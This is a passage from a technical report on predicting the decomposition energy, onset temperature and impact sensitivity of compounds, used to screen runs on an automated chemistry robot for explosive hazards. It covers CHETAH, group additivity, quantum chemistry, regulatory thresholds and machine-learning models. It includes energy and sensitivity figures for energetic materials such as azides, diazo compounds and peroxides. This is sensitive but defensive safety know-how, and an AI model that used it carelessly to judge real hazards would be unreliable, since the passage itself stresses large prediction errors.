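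The rule was also meant to help chemists judge whether they could handle a compound safely, and the Koenen test is harsher than normal handling. AstraZeneca's risk ranking is likewise for controlled small-scale work, not for strong heating in a closed space. It puts compounds with one nitro group, at least eight carbons and no other high-energy group in the lower-risk class, and specifically mentions 2-methyl-4-nitroindole.

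A robot that dries a compound and then heats it in a capped vial creates some of the conditions this ranking leaves out. The vial would not get as hot as the Koenen tube, but it has no vent. The lower-risk label would be a poor reason to skip further checks for that run.

### Losartan and the opposite error

The same rules can flag losartan, a medicine that millions of people take. Its formula is C₂₂H₂₃ClN₆O and its molar mass is 423 g/mol. With 22 carbons and one tetrazole, it easily passes the rule of six. It would also pass the azide ratio, at (22 + 1) / 6 = 3.8, if that rule covered tetrazoles.

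Under AstraZeneca's weight limit, however, losartan belongs in the higher-risk class, because the four nitrogens in its tetrazole contribute 56 g/mol, or 13% of the molecule's weight. "Azide nitrogen" is an awkward term for a tetrazole, which has no azide group in its usual form, but the classification is the same even if only three of the ring's nitrogens count, which gives 10%. With all four counted, the figure for the potassium salt in the tablets is 12%.

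A molecule with one tetrazole ring would fall below 5% nitrogen only if its molar mass were above 1,120 g/mol, more than two and a half times that of losartan. The limit therefore puts nearly every tetrazole drug in the same class as 1H-tetrazole, which has one carbon atom and is 80% nitrogen. A robot making 200 mg of losartan would have to keep it in solution unless somebody had tested it.

That is probably a false alarm, and measuring the decomposition energy of a few milligrams by DSC would check it. "Test" is therefore a better response than "refuse". Once the result is recorded, the screen need not flag every new batch for the same reason.

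Losartan's oxygen balance is −206. A program that omitted the condition that the explosophore must contain oxygen would exempt losartan from classification as an explosive. That result might well be correct, but the same error clears AIBN.

### Why counting is not enough

The counting rules don't account for how the atoms are joined. Cumene hydroperoxide, an industrial reagent, and 3,4-dimethoxytoluene, a stable ether, both have the formula C₉H₁₂O₂, so they have the same oxygen balance (−231) and the same number of carbons. But the hydroperoxide has a weak bond between two oxygens, while all the bonds in the ether are much stronger.

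The structure check would detect that difference. But neither it nor any counting rule can distinguish between the two nitrobenzenesulfonyl chlorides, which gave opposite results in the Koenen test.

The number of carbons also doesn't show how fast a compound will decompose. Benzoyl peroxide has more carbons per explosophore than any other compound in the table, yet in AstraZeneca's pressure test its pressure rose more than 2,000 times as fast as that of 4-fluoro-3-nitrotoluene, which has half as many. Speed depends partly on how easily the first bonds break, and a peroxide bond breaks more easily than the bond between a nitro group and a benzene ring.

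Even as a measure of dilution, six carbons may be too few. Benzenediazonium chloride passes the rule because it has six carbons and one diazonium group. But its molar mass is 141 g/mol, so NOAA's energy figure for the diazo group works out at about 1,140–1,280 J/g, more than twice the United Nations threshold of 500 J/g. A chloride salt of this type would need roughly 20 carbons to fall below that threshold. The number would differ for other explosophores, because each releases a different amount of energy.

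## Computing how much energy a molecule could release

Counting rules don't account for the energy stored in a molecule's bonds. Chemists record this energy as the heat of formation, the heat absorbed or released when one mole of a compound forms from its elements. Elements in their usual states, such as nitrogen gas or graphite, have a heat of formation of zero. A positive value means the compound holds more energy than the elements it came from.

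The decomposition energy is the compound's heat of formation minus that of its decomposition products, divided by the molar mass:

Q = 1000 × (H_compound − H_products) / M,

where both heats are in kJ/mol, M is in g/mol and Q comes out in J/g. A program can do this for a molecule that nobody has made, but it needs two things that nobody has measured: the molecule's heat of formation and the list of products.

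### 5-Aminotetrazole under two assumptions

5-Aminotetrazole is a useful test case because its energy release is already known from calorimetry to be 2,320 J/g. The molecule (CH₃N₅, 85.07 g/mol) is a tetrazole ring with an amino group on the ring's only carbon atom. Chemists use it widely as a building block, and *Mesoionic tetrazolium-5-aminides* also mentions its use for generating gas.

Chemeo's *1 Aminotetrazole*, a page in a chemical property database, gives a heat of formation of +207.8 kJ/mol for the solid. The structure drawn there has the amino group on a nitrogen, as in 1-aminotetrazole, but the page also cites solubility data for 5-aminotetrazole. The heat of formation is the value usually quoted for the 5-isomer, so the drawing is probably wrong. A program that searched by structure could assign this value to the wrong compound.

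The simplest assumption is that the molecule decomposes into its elements. Their heats of formation are zero, so the energy released is 207.8 kJ/mol, or 2,440 J/g.

CHETAH, a hazard-evaluation program from the standards body ASTM, instead selects the combination of products in its data bank that releases the most heat. Broadly, oxygen forms water first and then carbon dioxide, leftover hydrogen forms methane, and nitrogen forms nitrogen gas. 5-Aminotetrazole has no oxygen, so its three hydrogen atoms make three-quarters of a methane molecule. Methane's heat of formation is −74.9 kJ/mol, so this adds 56 kJ per mole of 5-aminotetrazole to the energy released.

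| Assumed products, per molecule | Heat released | Decomposition energy |
|---|---|---|
| C + 1.5 H₂ + 2.5 N₂ | 208 kJ/mol | 2,440 J/g |
| 0.25 C + 0.75 CH₄ + 2.5 N₂ | 264 kJ/mol | 3,100 J/g |
| Measured | 197 kJ/mol | 2,320 J/g |

The first estimate is 5% too high and the second 34% too high. The first is close partly by luck, because the compound does not simply decompose into its elements. *The mechanism and kinetics of decomposition of 5-aminotetrazole* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2008) uses quantum chemistry to study a route in which the molecule splits into hydrazoic acid and cyanamide. Hydrazoic acid alone has a heat of formation of about +294 kJ/mol, so this first step absorbs heat. The heat comes from later reactions, and a calorimeter would miss some of it if the hydrazoic acid escaped through a pierced lid.

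The choice of products hardly matters for screening here, because both estimates are far above any threshold a screen might use, but it matters much more for ordinary compounds.

### When the assumed products are wrong

The US National Bureau of Standards examined CHETAH for the Department of Transportation, which wanted a way to identify unstable cargo without testing everything. *An Appraisal of Methods for Estimating Self-Reaction Hazards* (Tsang and Domalski, 1974) compared the products CHETAH assumes with those chemists had observed in experiments. It also examined CRUISE, a program that selects the most thermodynamically stable mixture of products instead of the one that releases the most heat. The table shows some of the results, converted to joules per gram.

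| Compound | Observed products | CRUISE | CHETAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone | absorbs 1,610 | releases 1,020 | releases 1,710 |
| n-Butyl acetate | absorbs 440 | releases 850 | releases 1,250 |
| Di-tert-butyl peroxide | releases 1,240 | releases 1,400 | releases 2,770 |
| Nitromethane | releases 5,130 | releases 4,350 | releases 6,330 |

For the peroxide and nitromethane, both programs correctly predict that the compound releases a lot of heat, though CHETAH more than doubles the figure for the peroxide. For the two solvents, even the predicted direction of heat flow is wrong. Hot acetone breaks down into ketene and methane, which absorbs heat. CHETAH assumes that it becomes water, methane and carbon, which would release heat, but acetone has no easy route to those products.

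Tsang and Domalski tried to write better rules for predicting decomposition products, for example that esters should form carbon dioxide and methyl groups should form ethane. For butane and similar hydrocarbons, some of the rules gave heats within about 17 kJ/mol of the observed values. The rules were less accurate for acetone and butyl acetate. Tsang and Domalski concluded that no algorithm could produce realistic heats without chemical knowledge of how each compound decomposes. Reaction-prediction models might now suggest more plausible products, but their training data contains little about decomposition.

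CHETAH's figure is therefore an upper estimate. A low value is good evidence that a compound cannot release much heat by decomposing, provided the heat of formation used in the calculation is right. A high value may have been calculated for a reaction that never happens.

### Adding up fragments

CHETAH estimates heats of formation by group additivity, a method the chemist Sidney Benson developed. A group is an atom and the atoms attached to it. Each group has a tabulated contribution, derived from measurements on known compounds, and the molecule's heat of formation is roughly the sum of its groups' contributions.

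Take n-octane, a chain of eight carbons. Each end is a carbon attached to one carbon and three hydrogens, which contributes −42.7 kJ/mol. Each of the six carbons between them is attached to two carbons and two hydrogens and contributes −20.6. The sum is

2 × (−42.7) + 6 × (−20.6) = −209 kJ/mol,

and the value that Tsang and Domalski use is −208. The calculation takes almost no computing time.

The method needs a value for every group in the molecule, and the table may not have them all. In 1974, CHETAH's data bank had just over 850 entries, including whole compounds as well as groups. Tsang and Domalski had to estimate a value for a nitrogen attached to a hydrogen, a carbon and a nitro group. A chemist can make and record such an estimate, but software must not silently treat a missing group as zero. In a new heterocycle, the nitrogen-rich part is the most likely to be missing from the table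 and may also contribute most of the energy. If a group is missing, the program should return no answer and pass the molecule to a slower method.

Rings need their own corrections because strain is a property of the whole ring. The sum also leaves out interactions between atoms that are not near neighbours. For instance, the method gives 3-nitro- and 4-nitrobenzenesulfonyl chloride the same heat of formation.

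### Quantum chemistry

Quantum-chemical programs calculate the total energy of a molecule's electrons and nuclei from the positions of its atoms. They use physical laws, with approximations that make the problem manageable, so they need no table of groups. The total energy must then be compared with a known reference to get a heat of formation.

An atomization scheme compares the molecule with its separate atoms. The program computes the energy needed to break the molecule into free atoms, then subtracts it from the sum of the atoms' known heats of formation. For gaseous 5-aminotetrazole, the atoms' heats of formation add up to about 3,730 kJ/mol and the molecule's is 324 kJ/mol, so the atomization energy must be about 3,410 kJ/mol. Because the molecule's heat of formation is a small difference between two large numbers, a 1% error in the atomization energy shifts it by 34 kJ/mol, which is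 400 J/g for this molecule.

An isodesmic scheme avoids much of that error. It uses an imaginary reaction that has the same number of each type of bond on both sides, so that the program makes similar mistakes on both sides and they largely cancel. One such reaction for this compound is

5-aminotetrazole + methane → tetrazole + methylamine.

The program computes the heat of the reaction. If experiments have established the heats of formation of the other three molecules, the fourth can be calculated by subtraction. This works well when there are measurements for closely related molecules. A completely new ring system may have none, and then the scheme has the same weakness as group additivity.

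The most accurate methods have errors of about 4 kJ/mol for small molecules in the gas phase, or about 50 J/g for a molecule the size of 5-aminotetrazole. Density functional theory (DFT), which needs less computation and is the method chemists use most, can have errors several times as large in an atomization scheme, and they tend to grow with the size of the molecule. With a good isodesmic reaction, DFT is often nearly as accurate as the methods that need more computation.

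Accurate calculations take a lot of computing time. For coupled-cluster theory, the usual standard for accurate work, the time rises roughly with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long. A DFT calculation on a drug-sized molecule generally takes minutes to hours on an ordinary server. That is fast enough for the four substances in the nicotinic acid example, but a plate of 192 reactions with a dozen different substances each would need more than 2,300 calculations. At an hour each, they would take one server 96 days.

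Machine-learned potentials cut that time. These models are trained on large numbers of quantum-chemical calculations and estimate the energy of a new arrangement of atoms in a fraction of a second or so. They cannot be expected to be more accurate than those calculations, and they are least reliable for bonds that were rare in the training data, which are the bonds that matter most in a hazard screen.

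Recent potentials are fast enough to simulate the decomposition itself, so they can be used to check the assumed products. *A General Neural Network Potential for Energetic Materials* (2025) describes one for compounds of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, and uses it to simulate heating them from 300 to 3,000 K. In simulations with an older method, ReaxFF, some salts decomposed too early, below 500 K. For one oxygen-rich ammonium salt, the new model's simulated products included 9.7% nitrogen dioxide and 8.0% nitric oxide. Both gases have positive heats of formation, so a calculation that assumed all the nitrogen became nitrogen gas would overstate the heat released.

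*Shock Loading Accesses Reaction Pathways beyond Accelerated Thermolysis* (2026) reports simulations of heating 20 energetic compounds, using another potential. The compounds broke down in different ways but tended to form the same small molecules. This gives some support for using one standard list of products for strongly energetic compounds at high temperatures. It doesn't support using that list for acetone, or for a drug intermediate that slowly turns to tar at 80 °C.

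Both studies cover only four elements. Losartan contains chlorine and BOP contains phosphorus and fluorine, so a screen for drug chemistry would need a potential trained on many more elements.

### From gas to solid

Group additivity and quantum chemistry normally give heats of formation for the gas, but the robot handles solids and liquids. The correction for a solid is the heat of sublimation, the heat needed to turn the solid into gas:

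H_solid = H_gas − H_sublimation.

For 5-aminotetrazole, Chemeo lists a gas-phase enthalpy of formation of 323.8 kJ/mol and an enthalpy of sublimation of 116.0 kJ/mol. Subtracting the second from the first gives the solid's enthalpy of formation, the 207.8 kJ/mol used above. Skipping this subtraction would overstate the decomposition energy by 1,360 J/g, more than the choice of products changed it.

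Software also has to estimate the heat of sublimation of an unmade compound, either from similar compounds or from the molecule's surface area and how charge is spread over it. An error of 15 kJ/mol would not be unusual. That is about 180 J/g for 5-aminotetrazole but only 35 J/g for losartan, whose molecules are five times as heavy. Salts are harder because the program has to estimate the much larger energy that holds the ions together in the crystal.

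The calculated energy also depends on the physical states assumed for the molecule and its products. For acetic acid, CHETAH gives about 810 J/g when both the acid and the water it produces are gases. If the acid starts as a liquid, the energy is close to zero when the water leaves as steam and about 1,450 J/g when it condenses. All three figures are arithmetically correct, so a screen should use one convention throughout and take any threshold from data that follow it.

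### CHETAH's hazard ratings

CHETAH then converts its results into ratings of low, medium or high hazard. The 1974 version had four criteria, given here in joules instead of the original kilocalories.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum heat of decomposition | below 1,260 J/g | 1,260–2,930 J/g | 2,930 J/g or more |
| Heat of combustion minus heat of decomposition | above 20,900 J/g | 12,600–20,900 J/g | below 12,600 J/g |
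| Oxygen balance | below −160 or above +240 | −160 to −80, or +120 to +240 | −80 to +120 |
| y = 10 q² M / n | below 30 | 30–110 | above 110 |

In the last row, q is the maximum heat of decomposition in kilocalories per gram and n is the number of atoms in the molecule. The second criterion measures how much more heat the compound would release if it could also burn in air. A small difference means the molecule already contains most of the oxygen it could use.

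The ratings also depend on which decomposition products are assumed. On the first criterion, 5-aminotetrazole is a high hazard assuming its hydrogen forms methane, but a medium hazard assuming it decomposes into its elements.

The oxygen-balance limits in the table also have the opposite signs to those CSB reproduces, where high hazard runs from −120 to +80, probably because somebody reversed a sign. A peroxide with an oxygen balance of −95 is therefore a medium hazard in the table but a high hazard in CSB's version. CSB's version looks more sensible, because most organic compounds are short of oxygen.

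ASTM recommended combining the criteria by counting a compound as sensitive to shock if it rated high on the first, or medium or high on the second or third. In ASTM's own check on 218 organic compounds, CHETAH identified all 83 that were sensitive and wrongly flagged 16 others. Tsang and Domalski describe those 16 as sensitive too, but their figure of "about 12%" fits only if the 16 were among the 135 insensitive compounds.

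A detection rate of 100% with 12% false alarms is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's results when it applied the combined rule to 22 compounds of its own choice, ranging from detonators to solvents. The rule cleared only ethyl acetate, 1-octene, dimethyl ether and n-octane. It classed acetic acid, acetamide and ethyl chloride as sensitive to shock. ASTM had also set the limits for the first criterion using results for 120 compounds. If some of these were among the 218, the check was not fully independent.

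### The comparison with sensitivity tests

Tsang and Domalski then asked whether energy predicts how easily a compound starts to decompose. They collected published results from two kinds of test that heated the sample and one that struck it, and plotted each set against the heat of decomposition, the oxygen balance and the strength of the weakest bond.

Of the three measures, heat of decomposition was the worst predictor of sensitivity. Lead azide is sensitive enough to be used in detonators but releases about 1,550 J/g, while TNT is much less sensitive and releases about 4,520 J/g. CHETAH's first criterion therefore rated lead azide as a medium hazard and TNT as a high one. Oxygen balance was vaguely related to the test results, though the report suggests this may be accidental. Only bond strength agreed reasonably well with experience.

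The Bureau's follow-up, *A Second Appraisal of Methods for Estimating Self-Reaction Hazards* (Domalski, 1977), examined the opposite error, in which safe compounds are rated as hazardous. Domalski chose 22 compounds that the chemical industry generally regarded as safe, including urea, glycerol, sucrose and the amino acid glycine. None rated low on all four criteria, and all 22 would be flagged as hazardous if a medium or high rating on any of the first three were enough. For sucrose, CHETAH assumes complete conversion to carbon and steam, which gives a calculated energy release of about 1,600 J/g, more than AIBN releases in a calorimeter.

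Domalski concluded that CHETAH would probably catch a hazardous compound but would also flag many safe ones. The 22 compounds were chosen arbitrarily, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for ordinary laboratory work, but they do show that a screen should not refuse a run based on a CHETAH rating alone.

Both appraisals also point out that CHETAH ignores polymerization, in which small molecules join into long chains and release heat without decomposing. Domalski gives a heat release of about 1,090 J/g for styrene vapour turning into solid polystyrene. Styrene contains no explosophore, and a calculation based on decomposition would not account for the hazard from its polymerization, so the screen needs a separate check for compounds that polymerize.

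ASTM has since released newer versions of CHETAH, so these results are not a test of the current program. A larger table of groups would not solve the difficulty of guessing the products.

### Averages from measured compounds

A screen can also estimate the energy from averages for similar chemicals, which takes less computation and avoids guessing the products. Chervin and Bodman (2003), in *Method for Estimating Decomposition Characteristics of Energetic Chemicals*, sorted about 400 chemicals into classes by their energetic group and averaged the results within each class. To use such averages, the screen finds a molecule's energetic group with a structure search, looks up the average for that class and adjusts for the molecule's size. The earlier estimate for diazonium salts worked the same way.

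Because such averages come from real decompositions, they already allow for incomplete reactions and awkward products. Their weakness is the spread within each class. Two azo compounds show how large it can be. Roberts and Royle, in *Classification of Energetic Industrial Chemicals for Transport*, report DSC results from the British safety regulator's explosion laboratory of 1,301 J/g for AIBN and 1,105 J/g for azodicarbonamide, a foaming agent. Per mole, that is 214 and 128 kJ. Suppose a screen used the average of the two, 171 kJ/mol, for every azo compound:

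| Compound | Molar mass | Estimate from the average | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBN | 164 g/mol | 1,040 J/g | 1,301 J/g |
| Azodicarbonamide | 116 g/mol | 1,470 J/g | 1,105 J/g |

The estimates are wrong by 20% and 33% and put the two compounds in the wrong order, but they are good enough to show that both should be tested. A molecule with two energetic groups is harder to estimate because the groups may react with each other, so their averages cannot be added with confidence. The method also cannot estimate the energy from a group that is not in the table.

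For a first pass, this method probably offers the best balance of accuracy and effort among those covered here. Quantum chemistry is more useful when the class is missing or the average is close to a threshold.

### The 500 and 800 J/g lines

Regulators use decomposition energy mainly to decide which tests a compound can skip. Two thresholds matter for explosives, and each exempts a compound from different requirements.

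As OSHA states the rule, an organic substance is exempt from the explosives class if its decomposition releases less than 500 J/g and begins below 500 °C. According to the United Nations manual, the temperature limit is meant to leave out the many ordinary organic materials that decompose slowly above 500 °C and release a good deal of heat.

An organic material that releases less than 800 J/g can skip two tests. The first checks whether a detonation travels through the material, and the second checks whether the shock from a detonation sets it off. These tests use large samples, so the waiver saves a lot of material. A compound at 650 J/g would still need the tests that heat or ignite it in a confined space. The waiver's wording closely matches a proposal that ICCA (2008), the chemical industry's international council, made to the United Nations.

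Roberts and Royle give two energy thresholds based on tests of a wide variety of chemicals. Above 500 J/g, a substance may have some explosive properties, for example when heated in a closed space. Above 800 J/g, it may be able to detonate. However, AIBN and azodicarbonamide are both well above 800 J/g, and neither detonated in the laboratory's steel-tube test. AIBN deflagrated, and azodicarbonamide did not propagate a reaction at all.

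These regulatory limits apply to energies measured by calorimetry. They are poorly suited to CHETAH's maximum, which is above 800 J/g for all 22 compounds in the 1974 appraisal and is about 1,120 J/g for octane. A program that compared CHETAH's output with the limits would flag almost every chemical in the laboratory.

A more realistic estimate can be compared with the lines, but then its error matters. Dividing an error in kilojoules per mole by the molar mass converts it to joules per gram, so 40 kJ/mol is 200 J/g for a molecule of 200 g/mol and about 95 J/g for losartan. Uncertainty about the products adds to this error.

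Suppose a method gives 450 J/g for a new compound, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 J/g. The chance that the true value is above 500 J/g is then about 43%, so the estimate gives almost no reason to exempt the compound. The chance would fall to 5% only if the estimate were almost zero. With a standard deviation of 100 J/g, an estimate of 335 J/g would be low enough to bring the chance down to 5%.

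The same error does less harm at the upper line. A compound estimated at 1,000 J/g has about a one-in-four chance of being below 800 J/g, and an unnecessary DSC measurement would use only a few milligrams and perhaps an hour or two. It is therefore reasonable to test a compound on the basis of its computed energy, but not to skip a test on that basis unless the estimate is far below the line.

Measured values have errors too. The crucible affects the result, and Roberts and Royle cite earlier work showing that DSC can underestimate the energy available in practice, particularly for more energetic decompositions. A measured 480 J/g therefore should not count as a clear pass.

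### Energy is not sensitivity

Even an exact energy value would not show how readily or how fast a compound releases that energy. AIBN releases only 18% more energy per gram than azodicarbonamide. But in Roberts and Royle's impact tests, AIBN gave off smoke at 3 joules, while azodicarbonamide did not react at 50 joules. When the laboratory ignited each compound in a closed vessel, the pressure rose about three times as fast with AIBN.

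The thermal explosion theory that Tsang and Domalski use helps explain the difference. If no heat escapes, doubling the decomposition energy roughly halves the time a warm sample takes to reach thermal runaway. Lowering the activation energy, the energy barrier to decomposition, by 10 kJ/mol shortens that time about thirtyfold at 80 °C.

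## Predicting when a molecule will decompose and how easily

That sensitivity to the activation energy makes the onset temperature harder to predict than the decomposition energy. The energy depends only on the molecule at the start and the products at the end, but the onset temperature depends on the barrier between them. The usual equation for the rate is

k = A exp(−E / RT),

where k is the rate constant, E the activation energy, R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. A is roughly 10¹⁵ per second for a molecule that simply breaks in two. With a barrier of 160 kJ/mol, half of a compound held at 80 °C would decompose in about ten years. With 130 kJ/mol, it would take a little over three hours. An error of 30 kJ/mol in the barrier can therefore decide whether a compound survives the robot's overnight heating. In the decomposition energy, the same error comes to only 150 J/g for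 a molecule of 200 g/mol.

*Thermal Stability and Explosive Hazard Assessment of Diazo Compounds* (Green, Wheelhouse and colleagues, 2019) reports DSC measurements on 44 diazo compounds, reagents with two linked nitrogen atoms attached to a carbon. The samples were tested in sealed high-pressure crucibles. Apart from compounds with a second energetic group, most released around 102 kJ/mol, but their onset temperatures ranged from 75 to 160 °C. A class average would therefore predict the energy of a new diazo compound fairly well but its onset temperature poorly.

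Impact sensitivity depends on the properties of the solid as well as on barriers. A blow heats a crystal unevenly, and the energy can concentrate at voids, cracks and grain boundaries, so crystal form and particle size affect the result. Purity does too. Green and colleagues cite a report that pure mesyl azide, a common reagent, was not impact-sensitive but a slightly impure sample was highly sensitive. A program that uses only the molecular structure must predict the same sensitivity for both samples.

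### The weakest bond

The simplest physical approach assumes that decomposition starts when the molecule's weakest bond breaks. A program cuts each likely bond in turn and computes the energies of the two fragments. The bond dissociation energy is

D = E(fragment 1) + E(fragment 2) − E(molecule),

and the lowest value serves as a proxy for stability. This suits peroxides well, because they usually do decompose by splitting between the two oxygens. It also fits the National Bureau of Standards' 1974 appraisal, in which bond strength was the only measure that agreed reasonably well with experience.

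Machine learning can replace most of the computing. Gou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring an accurate machine learning model to quickly estimate stability*, collected 778 energetic compounds from the literature, computed the strength of the weakest bond in each and trained a model on the results. Its predictions differed from the computed values by 8.8 kJ/mol on average. In the rate equation, an error of that size changes the predicted rate at 80 °C by a factor of about 20. The study compared the predictions with calculated bond strengths, not measured stability.

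The minimum bond energy a screen should require is also unclear. Gou and colleagues give 80 kJ/mol as the usual minimum for calling an energetic molecule stable, and 120 kJ/mol for practical use. If the barrier to decomposition equals the bond energy, a compound at 120 kJ/mol would lose half its molecules in under seven minutes at 80 °C. Neighbouring molecules in a solid may slow this by holding the fragments together, but 120 kJ/mol would still be a poor threshold for an overnight run.

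The proxy can also work for one family of compounds but not another. *Models for predicting impact sensitivity of energetic materials* examines 70 compounds in three families. For nitroaromatics, in which the nitro group sits on a benzene-type ring, the best predictor was the bond energy divided by the calculated temperature of the explosion, which accounted for 81% of the variation in impact sensitivity. When each compound was left out in turn and predicted from the others, the typical error was 6.1 joules. For nitramines, in which the nitro group sits on a nitrogen atom, the energy of the nitrogen–nitro bond had almost no predictive value. Even the nitroaromatic predictor is too imprecise near the 2-joule transport limit, because a prediction of 8 joules is only about one typical error above it.

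### When another reaction starts first

In a rearrangement, a molecule starts to form a new bond before the old one has completely broken. The energy released by forming the new bond offsets some of the energy needed to break the old one, so the barrier to decomposition can be well below the bond dissociation energy.

Many nitrogen-rich compounds decompose this way. An azide usually loses two of its three nitrogen atoms as gas and keeps the third. Yet for 26 of the 778 compounds, Gou and colleagues list the bond between carbon and the azide group as the weakest, though that bond stays intact in this reaction. The formula for D does not apply to the ring bonds in tetrazoles, because cutting one bond in a ring leaves a single piece. In the route that quantum chemists studied for 5-aminotetrazole, two ring bonds break and the molecule splits into hydrazoic acid and cyanamide.

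Impurities can also open an easier route to decomposition. For example, NOAA warns that traces of copper lower the onset temperature of diazonium salts. The calculation covers only an isolated molecule, and nobody would think to include the copper unless it was on the list of substances.

Some decompositions also speed themselves up, because a product catalyses the reaction. A simple version has the rate

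rate = k x (1 − x),

where x is the fraction already decomposed. The rate is close to zero at the beginning and greatest when half the compound has gone. Such a compound can sit quietly for hours and then decompose quickly without any rise in the heater's temperature. A DSC run that climbs several degrees a minute may pass the dangerous temperature before enough catalyst has formed, so even a measured onset can mislead. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, training material from the British-based chemical engineers' institution, warns against assuming simple kinetics for self-accelerating reactions, for mixtures of phases and for reactions with several steps or routes.

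All of these errors overestimate stability, because an easier route can only make a compound less stable than its weakest bond suggests. A screen can therefore flag a molecule for having a very weak bond, but it should not clear one just because all its bonds look strong.

### Learning onset temperatures from data

The statistical approach describes each molecule with a set of numbers, called descriptors, and fits a formula that relates them to measured results, without modeling the decomposition mechanism. Descriptors range from atom counts to computed charges and surface areas.

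Green and colleagues needed only one descriptor for diazo compounds with a substituted benzene ring. The Hammett constant, σ, measures how strongly a group on the ring pulls electrons away from it (positive) or pushes them towards it (negative). Their equation is

onset (°C) = 107.5 + 28.69σ.

Groups that donate electrons lower the onset temperature. The chemists made two new compounds to test the equation. The first had a phenoxy group, for which σ is −0.50, so the predicted onset was 107.5 − 14.3 = 93 °C. The measured onset was 95 °C. The second had a phenyl group, with a predicted onset of 102 °C and a measured onset of 108 °C.

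Errors of 2 and 6 °C are excellent, but the test covered only two compounds. The equation applies only to groups para or meta to the diazo group, because the Hammett constant does not account for crowding. When a bulky group such as chlorine was in the ortho position, right next to the diazo group, the onset was about 20 °C lower. The bulky group probably twists the ring out of line with the diazo group, which weakens the electronic stabilisation. A program that applied the equation to such a compound would overestimate its stability. In another compound, with a pyridine ring in place of the benzene ring, the diazo group closed into a triazole, and the product was far more stable than any of the others.

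*An Explosophore-Based Approach Towards the Prediction of Energetic Material Sensitivity Properties* (2021) takes a similar approach to azides and tetrazoles, with separate linear models for each group that use quantum-chemical descriptors of the group itself. If a molecule has several energetic groups, the method is meant to identify the one that triggers decomposition. Its tests on further tetrazoles used only computer-generated structures, as a screen must before synthesis.

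Attempts to cover all of chemistry with one formula have been much less accurate. Baati's (2016) doctoral thesis at the Swiss university EPFL, *Predictive Models for Thermal Stability and Explosive Properties of Chemicals*, used several hundred DSC measurements to model five features of the main peak, including the temperature at which heat release is fastest. The table gives the average error for that temperature, as a percentage of its value in degrees Celsius.

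| Compounds in the model | Used for fitting | Held back for testing | Error in fitting | Error in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro compounds | 16 | 3 | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Mixed selection | 22 | 3 | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Whole collection | 337 | 38 | 31% | 36% |

For a peak at 250 °C, 3.2% is 8 °C and 36% is 90 °C. The model of the whole collection accounted for only about a fifth of the variation among the 38 test compounds. Baati found that repeated runs on the same compound generally agreed on temperature to within about 1%, so poor measurements do not explain the poor fit. The good result for nitro compounds is based on only three test compounds. In the same family, the model for peak height was off by 89% on average in testing, and it predicted that 3-nitroaniline would absorb heat.

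Baati then sorted 200 DSC curves into seven clusters by shape and fitted a separate model to each. The average error in peak temperature on test compounds fell to 7%. This figure is too favourable for screening molecules that haven't been made, because Baati assigned the test compounds to clusters using their measured curves, which unmade molecules don't have. For these molecules, the thesis offers a decision tree that assigns clusters based on structure. It correctly placed over 90% of the new compounds from one cluster but did not correctly identify those from another.

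A predicted temperature also applies only to the kind of test the model was trained on. When Green and colleagues tested p-acetamidobenzenesulfonyl azide, a widely used reagent, the DSC onset, found by the usual graphical method, was 156 °C at a heating rate of 5 °C a minute and 138 °C at 2 °C a minute. The more sensitive ARC detected self-heating at 100 °C. A model trained on DSC onsets at 5 °C a minute could predict the first value exactly and still be 56 °C too high for judging a large, well-insulated batch. Peak temperatures, like those in the table, are even higher than onset temperatures, so a screen should not substitute one for the other.

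### The 2025 models of impact sensitivity

In *Understanding impact sensitivity of energetic molecules by supervised machine learning*, Quayle, Mohan and colleagues (2025) gathered Fallhammer-type results for 485 energetic molecules. They split the molecules into two classes at 8 joules, trained models on a random 75% and tested them on the rest. Using two classes let them include results reported only as "above 40 joules" and reduced the effect of scatter between laboratories.

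The best model classified 79% of the test molecules correctly, compared with 95% of the training molecules. For safety, that overall figure matters less than the two kinds of error behind it:

| Measured result | Classed as more sensitive | Classed as less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 8 joules or less (47 molecules) | 33 | 14 |
| Above 8 joules (75 molecules) | 12 | 63 |

The model detected 70% of the 47 more sensitive compounds and missed the other 14. With so few compounds, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. Classing every molecule as less sensitive would have been 61% accurate overall but detected none of the more sensitive compounds. Splitting the data at random probably also inflated the model's results, because the training data may include close relatives of the test molecules.

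The 8-joule threshold comes from explosives research, where it roughly separates two categories of material, and compounds above it are not necessarily safe to handle. AstraZeneca tests up to 49 joules, so a compound that reacted at 15 joules would concern the company even though it belongs to this model's less sensitive class. When Quayle and colleagues tried five narrower classes, accuracy fell to 48%, although most wrong predictions were in a neighbouring class.

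A more physical method tracks the energy of an impact as it passes from slow vibrations of the whole crystal into faster vibrations within each molecule, which can stretch a weak bond until it breaks. Hemingway, Quayle and colleagues (2025) calculated this transfer for 33 crystals in *Predicting impact sensitivities for an extended set of energetic materials*. The method identified the most sensitive compounds, but it was worse at telling the less sensitive ones apart, and two compounds were far from the trend. Counting only the vibrations that stretch weak bonds improved the results considerably, but this change came from studying the same 33 crystals and still needs to be tested on others.

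Unlike predictions based on the structure of a single molecule, the method can account for crystal form. But it requires data on how the molecules pack together, which chemists normally get by growing a crystal and measuring it, and the planner's untested heterocycle has no crystal to measure.

The quality of the data will also limit how accurate better models can be. Hemingway and colleagues list temperature, humidity, purity, crystallinity, particle size and even the operator's experience as reasons measured impact sensitivities vary. If two laboratories report different sensitivities for the same compound, a model's prediction cannot match both.

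### Overfitting

A statistical model can match its training data closely without capturing a pattern that holds for other molecules. This problem, called overfitting, is a particular risk with small datasets. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, but that fit is no evidence that it will predict a third. Similarly, a linear formula with as many adjustable numbers as there are compounds can usually reproduce every measurement exactly, including the noise.

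An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model of ring compounds uses 44 descriptors for 32 compounds and reaches an R² of 0.97. R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that a model accounts for, so 0.97 looks nearly perfect. Cross-validation repeatedly leaves out some of the compounds, refits the model to the others and predicts the ones left out. Suppose that under this test the errors more than triple:

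| Property | Error on the fitted compounds | Error under cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition energy | 204 J/g | 654 J/g |
| Decomposition temperature | 14 °C | 52 °C |

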